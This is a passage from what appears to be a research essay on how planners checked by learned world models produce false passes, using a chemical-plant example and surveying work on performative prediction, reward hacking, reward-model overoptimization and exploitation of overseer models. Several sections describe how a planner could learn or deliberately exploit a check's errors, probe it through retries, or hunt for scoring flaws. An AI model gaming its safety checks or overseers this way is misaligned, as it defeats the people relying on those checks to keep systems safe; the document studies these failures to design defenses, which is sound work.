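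This works only if the model includes the batch. Song and Cai show why data alone may not supply such missing links. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody makes the relevant intervention on a given occasion, and $r$ the chance of detecting its effect. Under their assumptions, finding all of $m$ true links with probability at least $1-\delta$ requires at most

$$\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{q\,r}$$

occasions per link. For ten links, a 1% chance of missing any, $q = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$, this is 277 occasions. If $q$ is zero, no number is enough. The plant's operators never leave the valve at 40% with a reactive batch, and they shouldn't try it, because the tank would reach 11 bar. Chemists could instead test a small sample in a strong vessel, but they would first have to suspect that some batches differ.

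Adding causal structure to an existing learned model can also backfire. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports that treating actions as interventions made results worse when the model's internal variables were learned only for prediction. Those variables didn't correspond to the things the actions changed.

Engineers need less causal knowledge to build a cautious model. If the model allows for a reactive batch on any day, its predictions include a peak of 11 bar at 40%, and the schedule fails the check even though nobody knows how operators recognize these batches. The engineers still have to know that such batches exist.

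### Predictions that change what they predict

People are a harder case because they react to plans and to the check itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars, which would invalidate safety records from before the change. They also argue that using powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

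Researchers call a forecast "performative" if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the route becomes congested, although none of them is trying to manipulate the system.

Something similar could happen in the plant's control room. Suppose a fault that operators can correct occurs on 1% of days. Alert operators catch 90% of these faults, so the risk is 0.1% per day. Relaxed operators catch only half, so the risk is 0.5%. If operators stay alert only when the published risk is 0.3% or more, no published number can be correct. Publishing 0.1% makes the real risk 0.5%, and publishing 0.5% makes it 0.1%. Retraining the model after each change would make the forecast alternate between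 the two forever.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses the same problem in Covid-19 forecasting. A forecast of many cases can lead to social distancing, and so to few cases. The paper's solution is to make the forecast conditional on people's response. The plant could publish a risk of 0.1% if operators are alert and 0.5% if they are relaxed. Both numbers stay correct as long as publishing them affects the risk only through the operators' alertness.

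*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests another approach, which is to ask what would happen if the AI's output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. This helps to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. But in the control room example, the answer would be 0.1%, the risk when operators haven't seen the forecast, and publishing that number would raise the risk to 0.5%. The paper adds a second copy of the system to assess whether revealing an answer could cause harm.

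LawZero's newer design, from Bengio and colleagues, accounts for the effects of publishing a prediction by treating the published answer as an intervention. If several answers would each come true once published, the system chooses among them by explicit rules. If none would, it can choose one that comes close to being true once published. The predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which removes one incentive to steer events.

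Trials can also give false reassurance. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies how well findings from a sample apply to the wider population when predictions affect both. In the worst case, the predictions change the sample in ways that make them come true, but change the population in ways that make them fail. For example, operators in a closely watched trial might stay alert and confirm a risk of 0.1%, while operators at other plants read the result and relax, raising the risk there.

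The check needs only an upper bound on the risk, which is easier to provide than a correct forecast. A bound of 0.5% holds whether the operators are alert or relaxed, so it stays true even if publishing it changes how alert they are. But the engineers have to anticipate every reaction that matters. After a year without an accident, the owner might decide that the night shift no longer needs an operator, and the risk on those nights would be 1%.

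## Adversarial effects: planners that represent where the model errs

In every failure so far, the planner needed information only about how much product a schedule makes and whether it passes the check. A planner that also had some information about the world model's mistakes could write schedules that exploit them. It would then need much less search to find a false pass, and sometimes none.

### Different goals and knowledge of the metric

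Manheim and Garrabrant call an effect adversarial when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the metric to fail. Their stricter version also requires the agent to make its own selection knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. In the plant, an adversarial planner writes schedules with the check in mind.

This doesn't add a new way for the prediction to be wrong. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the agent works by worsening a regressional error, creating an extremal one, or intervening in the world. So each kind of false pass from the earlier sections has an adversarial version:

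| Effect | Planner that knows only tonnage and pass marks | Planner that represents the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Keeps the most productive passing schedule, which happens to have a favorable error | Proposes schedules whose pressure it knows the model underestimates |
| Extremal | Drifts up to 104 °C because hotter runs make more product | Goes straight to 104 °C because it knows the model's curve is too flat there |
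| Causal | Finds by chance that schedules that recalibrate the gauge pass at higher feed rates | Recalibrates the gauge on Monday so that Tuesday's check starts from a false reading |

Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately, under the name "cobra effects". In the story behind the name, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In such a case, the regulator changes the agent's goal from $G_A$ to $G_A + M_R$, where $M_R$ is the regulator's metric. If the owner trained a planner with a bonus for every bar of predicted margin, predicted pressure would become part of the planner's goal even if it had not been before. The planner could then earn the bonus by cooling the tank or by finding schedules whose margin the model overestimates.

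### A metric made from the errors

Manheim and Garrabrant also give a small model of an agent that turns the regulator's selection to its own purposes. They name it after Campbell's law, which warns that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The model has two equations:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

For the plant, $G_R$ is the real safety margin, $X$ is the amount by which the world model underestimates the pressure, and $M_R$ is the predicted margin. $G_A$ is the planner's goal, such as tonnage compared with the average schedule. The planner selects on $M_A$, the product of tonnage and error, rather than on tonnage directly.

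This is a strange choice at first sight, because a schedule with low tonnage and an overestimated pressure also gets a high $M_A$, as the product of two negative numbers. Manheim and Garrabrant write that $G_A$ and $M_A$ have zero correlation over all states when $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. That needs one more condition. If $X$ is independent of $G_A$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A^2]\,\mu - E[G_A]^2\,\mu = \mu\,\mathrm{Var}(G_A),$$

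which is zero only if $\mu = 0$. If the model underestimated the pressure by 1 bar on average, with a standard deviation of 1 bar, the correlation would already be 0.71 before any check.

Let $\mu = 0$, and suppose as before that half of all schedules are unsafe and that the real margins and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 bar. Tonnage averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and is unrelated to both. Before the check runs, the planner makes a shortlist of schedules with an $M_A$ of 10. Half of them make 105 tonnes, and the model underestimates their pressure by 2 bar. The other half make 95 tonnes, and the model overestimates their pressure by 2 bar.

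| Schedules on the shortlist | Share that passes | Share of those passing that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tonnes, pressure underestimated | 98% | 49% |
| 95 tonnes, pressure overestimated | 2% | 0% |

The shortlist averages 100 tonnes, so the planner has gained nothing yet. The check then rejects nearly all the unproductive schedules, and the ones that pass average almost 105 tonnes. About 48% of them are unsafe, compared with 25% if the planner had submitted schedules at random. The owner's selection produced the planner's gain without being strict, since the pass mark was an ordinary margin of zero.

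To calculate $M_A$, the planner has to know $X$ for each schedule, which is a demanding requirement. This knowledge helps only because the planner commits to a shortlist before it sees any verdicts. If a tonnage-seeking planner could freely check a fixed set of schedules, it would do best by taking the most productive one that passes, whether or not it knew the errors.

### Information, motive and ability

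A planner can't exploit a world model's errors without some information about them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, distinguishes levels of access to an evaluating system. With black-box access, an attacker has only a general idea of how the evaluation works. With gray-box access, it can also submit inputs and see the results, and with white-box access, it has the weights and source code. A planner that is allowed to try again after a rejection has gray-box access.

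Each pass or fail gives the planner at most one bit of information, but a few bits can be enough. Suppose the planner has a list of a million possible flaws in the world model, exactly one of which is real. If it could always write a schedule that passes only when the real flaw is in a chosen half of the list, it would find the flaw in 20 submissions. Real flaws won't divide so neatly, but a limit of ten submissions per schedule is still a weak way to keep them hidden for a year. Hiding the model's equations is also weak protection, according to the FAR.AI essay, because human researchers have often attacked systems successfully on the first try without any access to those systems.

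The planner may not need to learn about the check. If it has a better model of the plant, one that includes the scale in the pipes, it can compare its own predictions with the check's expected output.

A planner that represents the model's error also needs an objective that rewards exploiting it. Suppose schedule B, which could burst a tank, makes 110 tonnes a day and the best safe schedule makes 100. A planner that counts only the next 24 hours of product prefers B. A planner that counts the whole year's product might use the same information to avoid B. If a burst tank stops production for 100 days, the plant loses 10,000 tonnes, so the extra 10 tonnes are worth the risk only if the chance of a burst is below 0.1%. Counting the whole year's product wouldn't protect people from harms that don't reduce production, such as a leak into the river.

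Finally, the planner has to be able to write a schedule that uses the flaw. A planner that represents exactly how to make the pressure gauge give a false reading can't use this to do harm if schedules control only the feed, the heating and the cooling valve.

### From blind search to explicit knowledge

Planners differ in how much they represent the world model's errors. A planner that searches blindly doesn't represent them, and if it draws plans from a fixed distribution, its risk can't exceed the best-of-$N$ ceiling.

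A planner can also learn a tendency to write schedules that pass. Suppose the owner trains the planner before the plant opens, using only the check. At the start, 94.9% of its proposals are ordinary schedules that pass and make 100 tonnes. Another 5% are hot schedules that the check rejects, and 0.1% are hot schedules that wrongly pass and make 110 tonnes. The reward is a schedule's tonnage if it passes and zero if it fails. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of schedule by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

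| Rounds of training | Share of proposals that are false passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 75 | 57% |
| 100 | 94% |

The rejected schedules disappear after one round. The false passes then grow by 10% relative to the ordinary schedules in each round, until they make up nearly all the schedules the planner writes.

This planner has never received a real pressure reading, but its settings now hold information about which hot schedules pass the check, and all of those passes are false. On its first day in the plant, it has a 94% chance of proposing one of these schedules without any search. The planner in the earlier example that redrew around its winners went through a similar process within a single search, but a trained planner carries the result over to new days.

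A planner with explicit knowledge of a flaw can reason from a description of it. For example, a programming mistake might make the world model count the cooling twice whenever a schedule repeats a valve command within the same minute. A much faster feed would produce a dangerous peak lasting 20 minutes, and the check would pass it only if the schedule repeated a command in each of those minutes. If a randomly drawn schedule repeats a command in one minute out of ten, the chance that it does so in all 20 is $10^{-20}$. A planner drawing a billion schedules per second would need about 3,000 years on average to find such a schedule.

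Training wouldn't help either, because there would be no successful schedules to reward. A planner that had read the model's code could write the schedule on the first attempt, so the best-of-$N$ ceiling doesn't apply to it.

The gap would be much smaller if each repeated command let the feed rise a little. A blind search could then add the repeats one at a time and keep each one that increased the tonnage. So explicit knowledge of a flaw matters most when partly exploiting it brings no reward.

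An engineer could test whether a planner has only learned a tendency or explicitly represents the world model's flaw by correcting that flaw. A planner with only a learned tendency would keep writing hot schedules, and the check would reject them until further training changed the tendency. A planner that represents the flaw could stop immediately and exploit another flaw it represents.

### Whether "adversarial" belongs with the other effects

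*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and points out that it is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically. This mixture makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The writer eventually accepted the mixture as probably the best available, but still wanted to divide the adversarial category further.

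The essay proposes separating rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards whose highest point is right but whose slopes leading there are misleading. As an example of misleading slopes, it describes an agent learning to cross a room that found rewards hard to get and penalties easy. The agent learned to walk out of bounds immediately, because that ended the episode with a score of zero. The essay also suggests a class for corrupted information, where influencing the report is easier than doing the work, as when executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae inflated earnings to collect bonuses.

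David Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already described the adversarial case in their paper as less clear than the others and in need of more work. In later work on multi-agent systems, he concluded that all their failures are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes a rival scheme with no adversarial category in its main list. It traces every failure to a mistake about cause and effect, which can concern which variables affect which (structure), how strongly they do so (function), or how the random part varies (randomness). For the plant, the unrecorded smell of the reactive batches involves a mistake about structure, the quadratic heat curve involves one about function, and errors with unexpectedly heavy tails involve one about randomness.

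Mateusz also sorts failures by how the mistake arose. The model may have been wrong from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the agent's own intervention may have broken it. An adversary appears only as one possible reason a model goes out of date. This doesn't seem to fit a planner that exploits a flaw the model had from the start. The mistake about repeated valve commands was in the code from the beginning, and the planner didn't change how the plant works.

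Manheim's conclusion fits the plant better. "Adversarial" describes who produced the failure and what they knew, while the other names describe how the prediction failed, so the categories overlap. What the planner knows still matters because it affects which precautions work. Measuring the reaction's heat at 104 °C removes the extremal error for every planner. Keeping the model's code secret would not stop a planner that was going to reach 104 °C anyway, but it might stop one that needed the code to find the repeated-command mistake.

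### Does hard search make every planner an adversary?

Some researchers argue that a strong enough search is an adversary whatever its designers intended. For checked plans, the argument has four premises:

1. Some plans pass the check and are unsafe.
2. Some of these false passes score higher on the planner's objective than every safe plan that passes.
3. The search reaches at least one of them.
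4. The system carries out the highest-scoring passing plan that the search has found.

If all four are true, the system carries out an unsafe plan. None of them requires the planner to know where the model errs, so the argument also applies to planners that don't know this.

The owner can try to make any of the premises false. A sound overapproximation makes premise 1 false, because it allows no false passes. Premise 2 depends on the objective, and it fails if overheating spoils the product. It also fails if the planner gets no credit for output beyond what the plant can sell. If that limit is 100 tonnes a day, a false pass that makes 110 tonnes is no better than a safe schedule that makes 100, although the planner might still pick the false pass in a tie.

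Premise 4 is false for a quantilizer, which chooses at random among the good plans. It's also false if the owner accepts the first schedule that passes and makes at least 90 tonnes.

Premise 3 is the hardest to judge in advance. If one passing schedule in a million is a false pass that beats every safe schedule, a planner that draws 1,000 passing schedules has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a planner that draws a million has a 63% chance. For the repeated-command mistake, premise 3 holds for a planner that has read the code and is seeking the extra tonnage, but not for any blind search that people could practically run.

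So the argument correctly shows that enough search can produce the same result as an attack, but calling the planner an adversary is misleading. Limiting the blind planner to 1,000 draws keeps the risk at 0.1%, but the same limit doesn't protect against a planner that needs only one draw.

### Diamonds and cheap fakes

These premises were central to an online debate about whether the safety of powerful AI has to withstand an adversary. The researcher who started it saw why a public chatbot needs protection against hostile users, but not where hostile pressure would come from in a system nobody was attacking.

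One participant, a pessimist on this question, answered that the pressure comes from the agent's own planning, and gave the example of an agent with three neural networks. One predicts the effects of actions, one suggests promising actions, and one scores the outcomes. A tree search combines them and picks the action that leads to the best score. If the scoring network gives some bad outcomes a very high score, the search tends to find them. The agent would treat the resulting plans as good ones, though its designers would see them as attacks on the scoring network.

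The pessimist's example was an agent meant to make diamonds, but whose scoring network can't tell diamonds from a certain kind of fake. An optimist replied that the agent would have no reason to look for the fakes. It had obtained real diamonds during training, so it had learned to pursue things that lead to them, such as studying geology or visiting jewelers. The fakes take different steps to make, so an agent following the steps for diamonds wouldn't produce fakes by accident.

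The pessimist then added that the fakes are much easier to make. The agent could make many more of them, so the plan with the highest score involves fakes, and a clever agent should think of it. Its values don't distinguish the fakes from the real things, so it wouldn't feel that it was cheating. The pessimist compared it to a person who cares about saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so their minds can be uploaded to a computer later. Nothing in the person's past resembled this plan, but it could still follow from what they value.

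Another participant made the same point with a role-playing game. The players discover that under the house rules, bread, garlic and a weak healing potion combine into an enormous explosive, and they use it to blow up the final villain. They are playing hard by rules that weren't written for hard play, with no hostility toward the game master.

The optimist answered that the agent's goals are things in the world, such as diamonds, rather than a high score. The agent uses the scoring network to help it choose. It can use its planning routine to find a way to get diamonds, and never has to search for whatever maximizes the network's output.

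Much of the disagreement was about the design of the agent. Both sides agreed about an agent that picks a future history $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{U(h)/T}$, where $U(h)$ is the history's score and $T$ is a small number called the temperature. With $T = 1$, a history that scores 10 points higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely. As $T$ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the history with the top score, so premise 4 holds and any reachable flaw in $U$ is dangerous. The optimist accepted this but thought that no sensible agent would plan that way, because scoring every possible plan takes too much computation and is fragile.

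Instead, the optimist expected agents to generate a modest number of plans like the ones that had worked before, and then choose among them. The optimist compared this to sampling 10,000 images from a network trained to produce natural-looking faces. The five images that a face classifier scores highest will probably still be faces, whereas an image made by adjusting pixels directly to raise the score might not look like anything. The optimist denied premises 3 and 4 of the argument, while the pessimist thought both hold for a capable agent.

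Limited sampling could be safe, as the pessimist conceded, but a designer would need to stay well below the $n$ bits of selection it takes to reach a harmful plan. A limit only slightly below $n$ is too generous. Each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit, so if the harmful plan turns up once in a million draws, a search with half a million draws uses one bit fewer but still has a 39% chance of finding it. Bringing the chance down to 1% means making only about 10,000 draws, which is between six and seven bits fewer.

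The pessimist and the optimist also disagreed about what training teaches the network that suggests actions. In one common design, the scoring network's output guides how this network changes. The pessimist imagined a scoring network that slightly overrates blue diamonds. The agent might learn to prefer blue, and might one day start painting diamonds if there were a bucket of blue paint nearby. This would be a learned tendency in the sense above, because the agent has absorbed an error without ever inspecting the scoring network. The optimist replied that the agent learns only from situations it has been in. For example, if it never came across counterfeit money in training, it would not have learned to find counterfeiting attractive.

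The pessimist suggested how a more general habit of hunting for flaws could develop. Suppose the agent finds a flaw about every 100 training steps and earns extra reward from it until people correct the scoring network 50 steps later. The correction removes the flaw but doesn't penalize the habit of looking for flaws, so the next discovery strengthens the habit again. The optimist expected this habit to lose ground to the habits of ordinary diamond-making, which earn reward all the time.

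The optimist's side of the debate drew on a series of essays about how agents come to value things. One of them, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, describes a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child want plans that she would rate highly, or she could make the child want to work hard. A child who wants high ratings finds more ways to exploit flaws in her judgment as it gets smarter. A child who wants to work hard has no reason to exploit those flaws, and if it can think about its own thinking, it will try not to fool itself, because that would make it work less hard.

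The essay sketches a program for such an agent, with diamonds as the goal. The program starts from an empty plan and accepts each change that increases the predicted number of diamonds. This is also a search for a higher score, so any protection from the agent's own errors has to come from which changes it considers. According to the essay, a reflective agent predicts which lines of thought would mislead it and avoids them. This seems plausible for mistakes the agent can anticipate, but less so for others.

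The optimist's defense has a bigger problem when plans are checked. An agent that values diamonds has reason to keep its diamond predictions accurate. The plant's planner likewise has reason to keep its tonnage predictions accurate, but not necessarily its pressure predictions. The check uses those, and to the planner the check is only an obstacle to making more product. The planner could therefore predict tonnage accurately and still exploit errors in the pressure predictions to pass the check. The defense would work if the planner valued a safe tank for its own sake, but the check is meant to let people use a planner without knowing whether it does.

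The pessimist's point about fakes also reduces to premise 2, that some schedules that falsely pass make more real product than any safe schedule. The planner doesn't have to confuse real product with fake product.

### Exploiting the overseer

FAR.AI's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, applies this worry to most plans for aligning AI. These plans use helper systems to train or verify a main system, the one that acts in the world. The essay argues that the helpers will be exploitable and that the main system will often have both the ability and the incentive to exploit them. It rates several approaches, and describes the ratings as subjective:

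| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward that trains the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Assistant to human overseers, for instance in a debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Source of examples for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitator of humans that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
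| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Ability and incentive need separate columns because a planner can be able to exploit a model's errors without having a reason to. The imitator that consults copies of itself has an accurate model of its own weaknesses, but its goal is to get useful answers, so it has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail.

A world model that checks plans is closest to an auditing tool, as long as the owner never trains the planner on its verdicts. The essay rates such tools as lower risk because the main system can't improve its attack by trial and error and gains nothing directly from a good result. The main system might still try to fool a final test if it understood its situation and had long-term goals. The plant's planner has a more direct incentive, since a rejected schedule makes no product. If it can also retry after rejections,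 it can learn by trial and error. The essay's risk rating for auditing tools therefore seems too low for a planner that submits schedules every day.

Developers can also put pressure on the check. The essay warns that they introduce some optimization if they use a helper's results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. For example, if the plant's engineers discard versions of the planner whose schedules often fail and keep those whose schedules pass, they are selecting for planners that get past the check, even though no planner was trained on a verdict. The essay adds that in practice the "adversary" might be a fairly stupid process, such as the standard algorithm for adjusting a neural network's weights.

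The argument depends on the main system being able to find weaknesses in the helpers. In support, the essay says that no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack, and that even superhuman Go programs had lost to attackers. Defenses also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. In 2022, an image classifier with a leading defense got 84% of ordinary images right, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. A world model with a similar defense might raise more false alarms on ordinary schedules.

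This evidence applies most strongly to a Level 1 world model, a black-box simulator that learned from logs, and less to equations that engineers wrote and audited. According to the essay, ordinary software has become much harder to break into over time, though few programs are free of flaws. The argument doesn't apply to a sound overapproximation.

In 2023, the essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Its standard for a solution was fairly low, since attackers could still trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade, as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe.

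The essay therefore favors work on methods that stay safe even if someone exploits a helper. For example, a chemical plant can have a relief valve that safely vents the tank at 9.8 bar. The valve responds to the real pressure, so knowing the world model's mistakes doesn't help a planner once the valve opens. To defeat the valve, the planner would need a schedule that raises the pressure faster than the valve can release it, or one that blocks the valve.

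## Experiments on search with and without knowledge of the errors

Researchers have tested planners that had no information about a world model's errors, and have trained other systems to find the errors of one particular opponent. Both kinds of search produced failures that the exploited model rated as successes, but they required very different amounts of information.

### Planning longer in a learned world model

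In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three published world models trained on recorded images and actions. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a spot shown in a goal image. In the Cube task, a robot arm has to move a cube. The models predict a list of numbers that a separate network extracts from an image, rather than the whole image. A plan's predicted cost is the distance between the numbers for its predicted end and those for the goal.

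One of the planners uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works in rounds:

1. Draw 300 plans from a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences. Each plan has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
2. Ask the world model where each plan ends, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost, and fit the distribution to them.
4. Repeat from step 1. After 30 rounds, return the average of the distribution as the plan.

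The other planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also samples variations of its current plan, but it doesn't discard the worse ones. In its standard form, it gives each plan a weight proportional to $e^{-c/T}$, where $c$ is the plan's predicted cost and $T$ is a temperature, and uses the weighted average as its new plan. With $T = 1$, a plan whose cost is 2 lower gets about seven times as much weight.

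Both methods redraw around their winners, like the plant's planner that searched in rounds. Neither keeps any record of where the model is wrong.

Tian and colleagues carried out CEM's current plan in a simulator after every round. On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling the whole time. Two other tasks showed the same pattern more weakly:

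| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (another door task) | 80% | 77% | 7% |

The last column counts problems solved by the plan from at least one round. On Wall, this was 122 of 148 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of those 122. So when the final plan failed, the search had usually found a working plan earlier and dropped it for one that the model rated higher.

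This happens only in some cases. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none.

Tian and colleagues call a plan "adversarial" if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. For Manheim and Garrabrant, the word implies an agent with a goal of its own, but here it does not. If predicted success counts as a pass, an adversarial plan is a false pass that a search without knowledge of the model's errors happened to favor.

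### Which effects the planning tests show

Part of the decline is regressional. Tian and colleagues carried out 50 of the plans that CEM was considering on Wall in a given round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans was real, and the rest was model error. At round 20, only 44% was real. This fraction is $k$ in the regressional formula. A likely reason for the drop is that the plans grow more alike as the search narrows, which leaves fewer real differences to select for.

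A purely regressional effect makes the chosen plan overrated but not worse. On Wall the true cost rose after round 11, which points to an extremal effect, and Tian and colleagues traced the rise to a mistake in the data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model was trained on both, and it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. The failing plans use actions that are too large, often larger than any in the training data.

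When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that CEM lost fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%. The same retraining on the original positions gave a success rate of only 42% on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training. The original model had passed the usual test on held-out data despite the mistake.

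Keeping every action within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall only from 52% to 37%. It changed nothing on Cube, because only 3% of the actions had been out of range. CEM had combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. For the plant, limiting each valve to settings found in the training data wouldn't ensure that the whole schedule resembled that data.

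These tests can't show a causal effect like the scale buildup in the plant's pipes. Each plan started from the same state in a simulator with fixed rules, so no plan could make the model less accurate for later plans.

Search can also be increased by adding plans per round or by adding rounds, and the two had different effects on Wall. CEM had 45% success there with three times as many plans per round (900), but 28% with twice as many rounds, even though the longer search looked at a third fewer plans in total. This fits the best-of-$N$ ceiling, which holds only while the proposal distribution stays fixed, because each new round changes that distribution. On Cube, however, tripling the plans gave 59% and doubling the rounds gave 64%, so the contrast on Wall is suggestive but not a general rule.

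### Why the model can't recognize its own false passes

If there were a sign that a world model was wrong about a plan, the check could reject that plan. Tian and colleagues looked for such a sign by measuring how well a score separates failing plans from working ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
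| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The top three scores use only the model's predictions, which the planner has already selected for their similarity to the goal. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a method that detects unusual predictions would not flag them.

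Tian and colleagues' remedy checks each plan against the states predicted for it. A small extra network estimates, from two successive predicted states, what the agent did to get from one to the other. If the plan specifies ten units of movement but the predicted states imply only five, the planner penalizes the plan. The network estimates only the sum of the actions in each block of five, because many different blocks lead to the same place.

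With this "round-trip check", CEM's success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. In another world model, MPPI's success on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. Planning took at most about 3% longer.

The more familiar remedy is an ensemble. Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors for Wall and penalized plans on which the five disagreed, which reached 61%. If all five had learned the same wrong positions, they would often have agreed on the wrong answer. Stopping the search at its best round did slightly worse still, at 56%.

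The round-trip check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. The check also doesn't make unlimited search safe, since doubling the number of rounds on Wall with the check in place reduced success from 76% to 65%. The planner minimizes the penalty along with the predicted cost, so it can also select for errors in the extra network.

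### From reaching a goal to staying safe

The world models in these tests predict success at a task, and the planners maximize that prediction. The plant's check only requires a plan to reach a passing score, so its planner is less likely to exploit errors in the prediction. The loss rates of 14% to 68% are therefore a poor guide to how often a checked planner would produce a false pass.

The mechanism does carry over if the objective conflicts with safety. A planner that searches in rounds for more product moves toward hot schedules, just as CEM moved toward large actions, and the model's output may give no warning when the planner reaches schedules that the model gets wrong.

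An agent can recover from a bad plan by making a new one. On Wall, replanning brought CEM's success to 88% with each search stopped after 10 rounds, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point to that. But a plant can't recover from a burst tank by replanning. Its engineers also couldn't copy the test, which carries out the plan from every round to see which ones fail, except in a simulator more accurate than the model they want to test.

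### Scores that models learn to beat

The best-known experiments on this kind of search use language models and reward models. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* selected and trained language models against a learned score and judged the results with a separate "gold standard" score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the gap between the two scores grew along predictable curves as optimization increased. The gold standard score declined less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

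*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how common such a decline is. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues optimized imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, collecting 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Suppose a hiker wants to go north but follows a compass that points east-northeast. Every 100 meters walked takes the hiker 38 meters north, until a fence running from northwest to southeast blocks the way. The hiker can still make progress in the compass direction by following the fence southeast, but every 100 meters now leads 71 meters south. If the compass had pointed north-northeast, the hiker would have turned northwest at the fence and kept gaining ground. In a planning problem, the fences are the limits on what any policy can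 do. Each one changes the direction of the search, so Karwowski and colleagues expect a decline more often when the proxy is less accurate and the optimization goes further.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of selecting harder among finished answers: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, which seems too strong given the other three. In a counterexample from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a score is too high by the same amount for every answer, so it still ranks them correctly and no amount of selection does harm. For ranking, it matters whether the errors favor the answers that selection favors. With a pass mark, a shared error can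 still do harm, as with the plant's scaled pipes.

The same paper describes a 2026 case in which someone optimized a language model's instructions. One change raised the model's score for good explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to use the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers evidence that such declines are often extremal. As $N$ grew, ordinary best-of-$N$ selection improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for answers unfamiliar to the reward model, the results kept improving. This looks like the opposite of the finding on Wall, where novelty scores failed. The difference may be that best-of-$N$ selects among finished answers, so unfamiliar ones still look unfamiliar, while CEM repeatedly revises its plans until their predicted end states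 look normal.

### Tests that pass wrong answers

A verifier that returns only a pass or a fail resembles the plant's check more closely than a reward model does. In the 2024 experiments where retrying led to many wrong programs being accepted, Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker language models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests. In 2026, Iyengar found the same link between lower accuracy and more false passes on three sets of programming problems. As in the plant's retry example, the same check is less reliable when the planner is worse.

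*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-$N$ selection assume an accurate verifier. In its analysis, the loss depends on both the verifier's error rates and how well the proposals cover the good answers.

### Attacks that aim at one system

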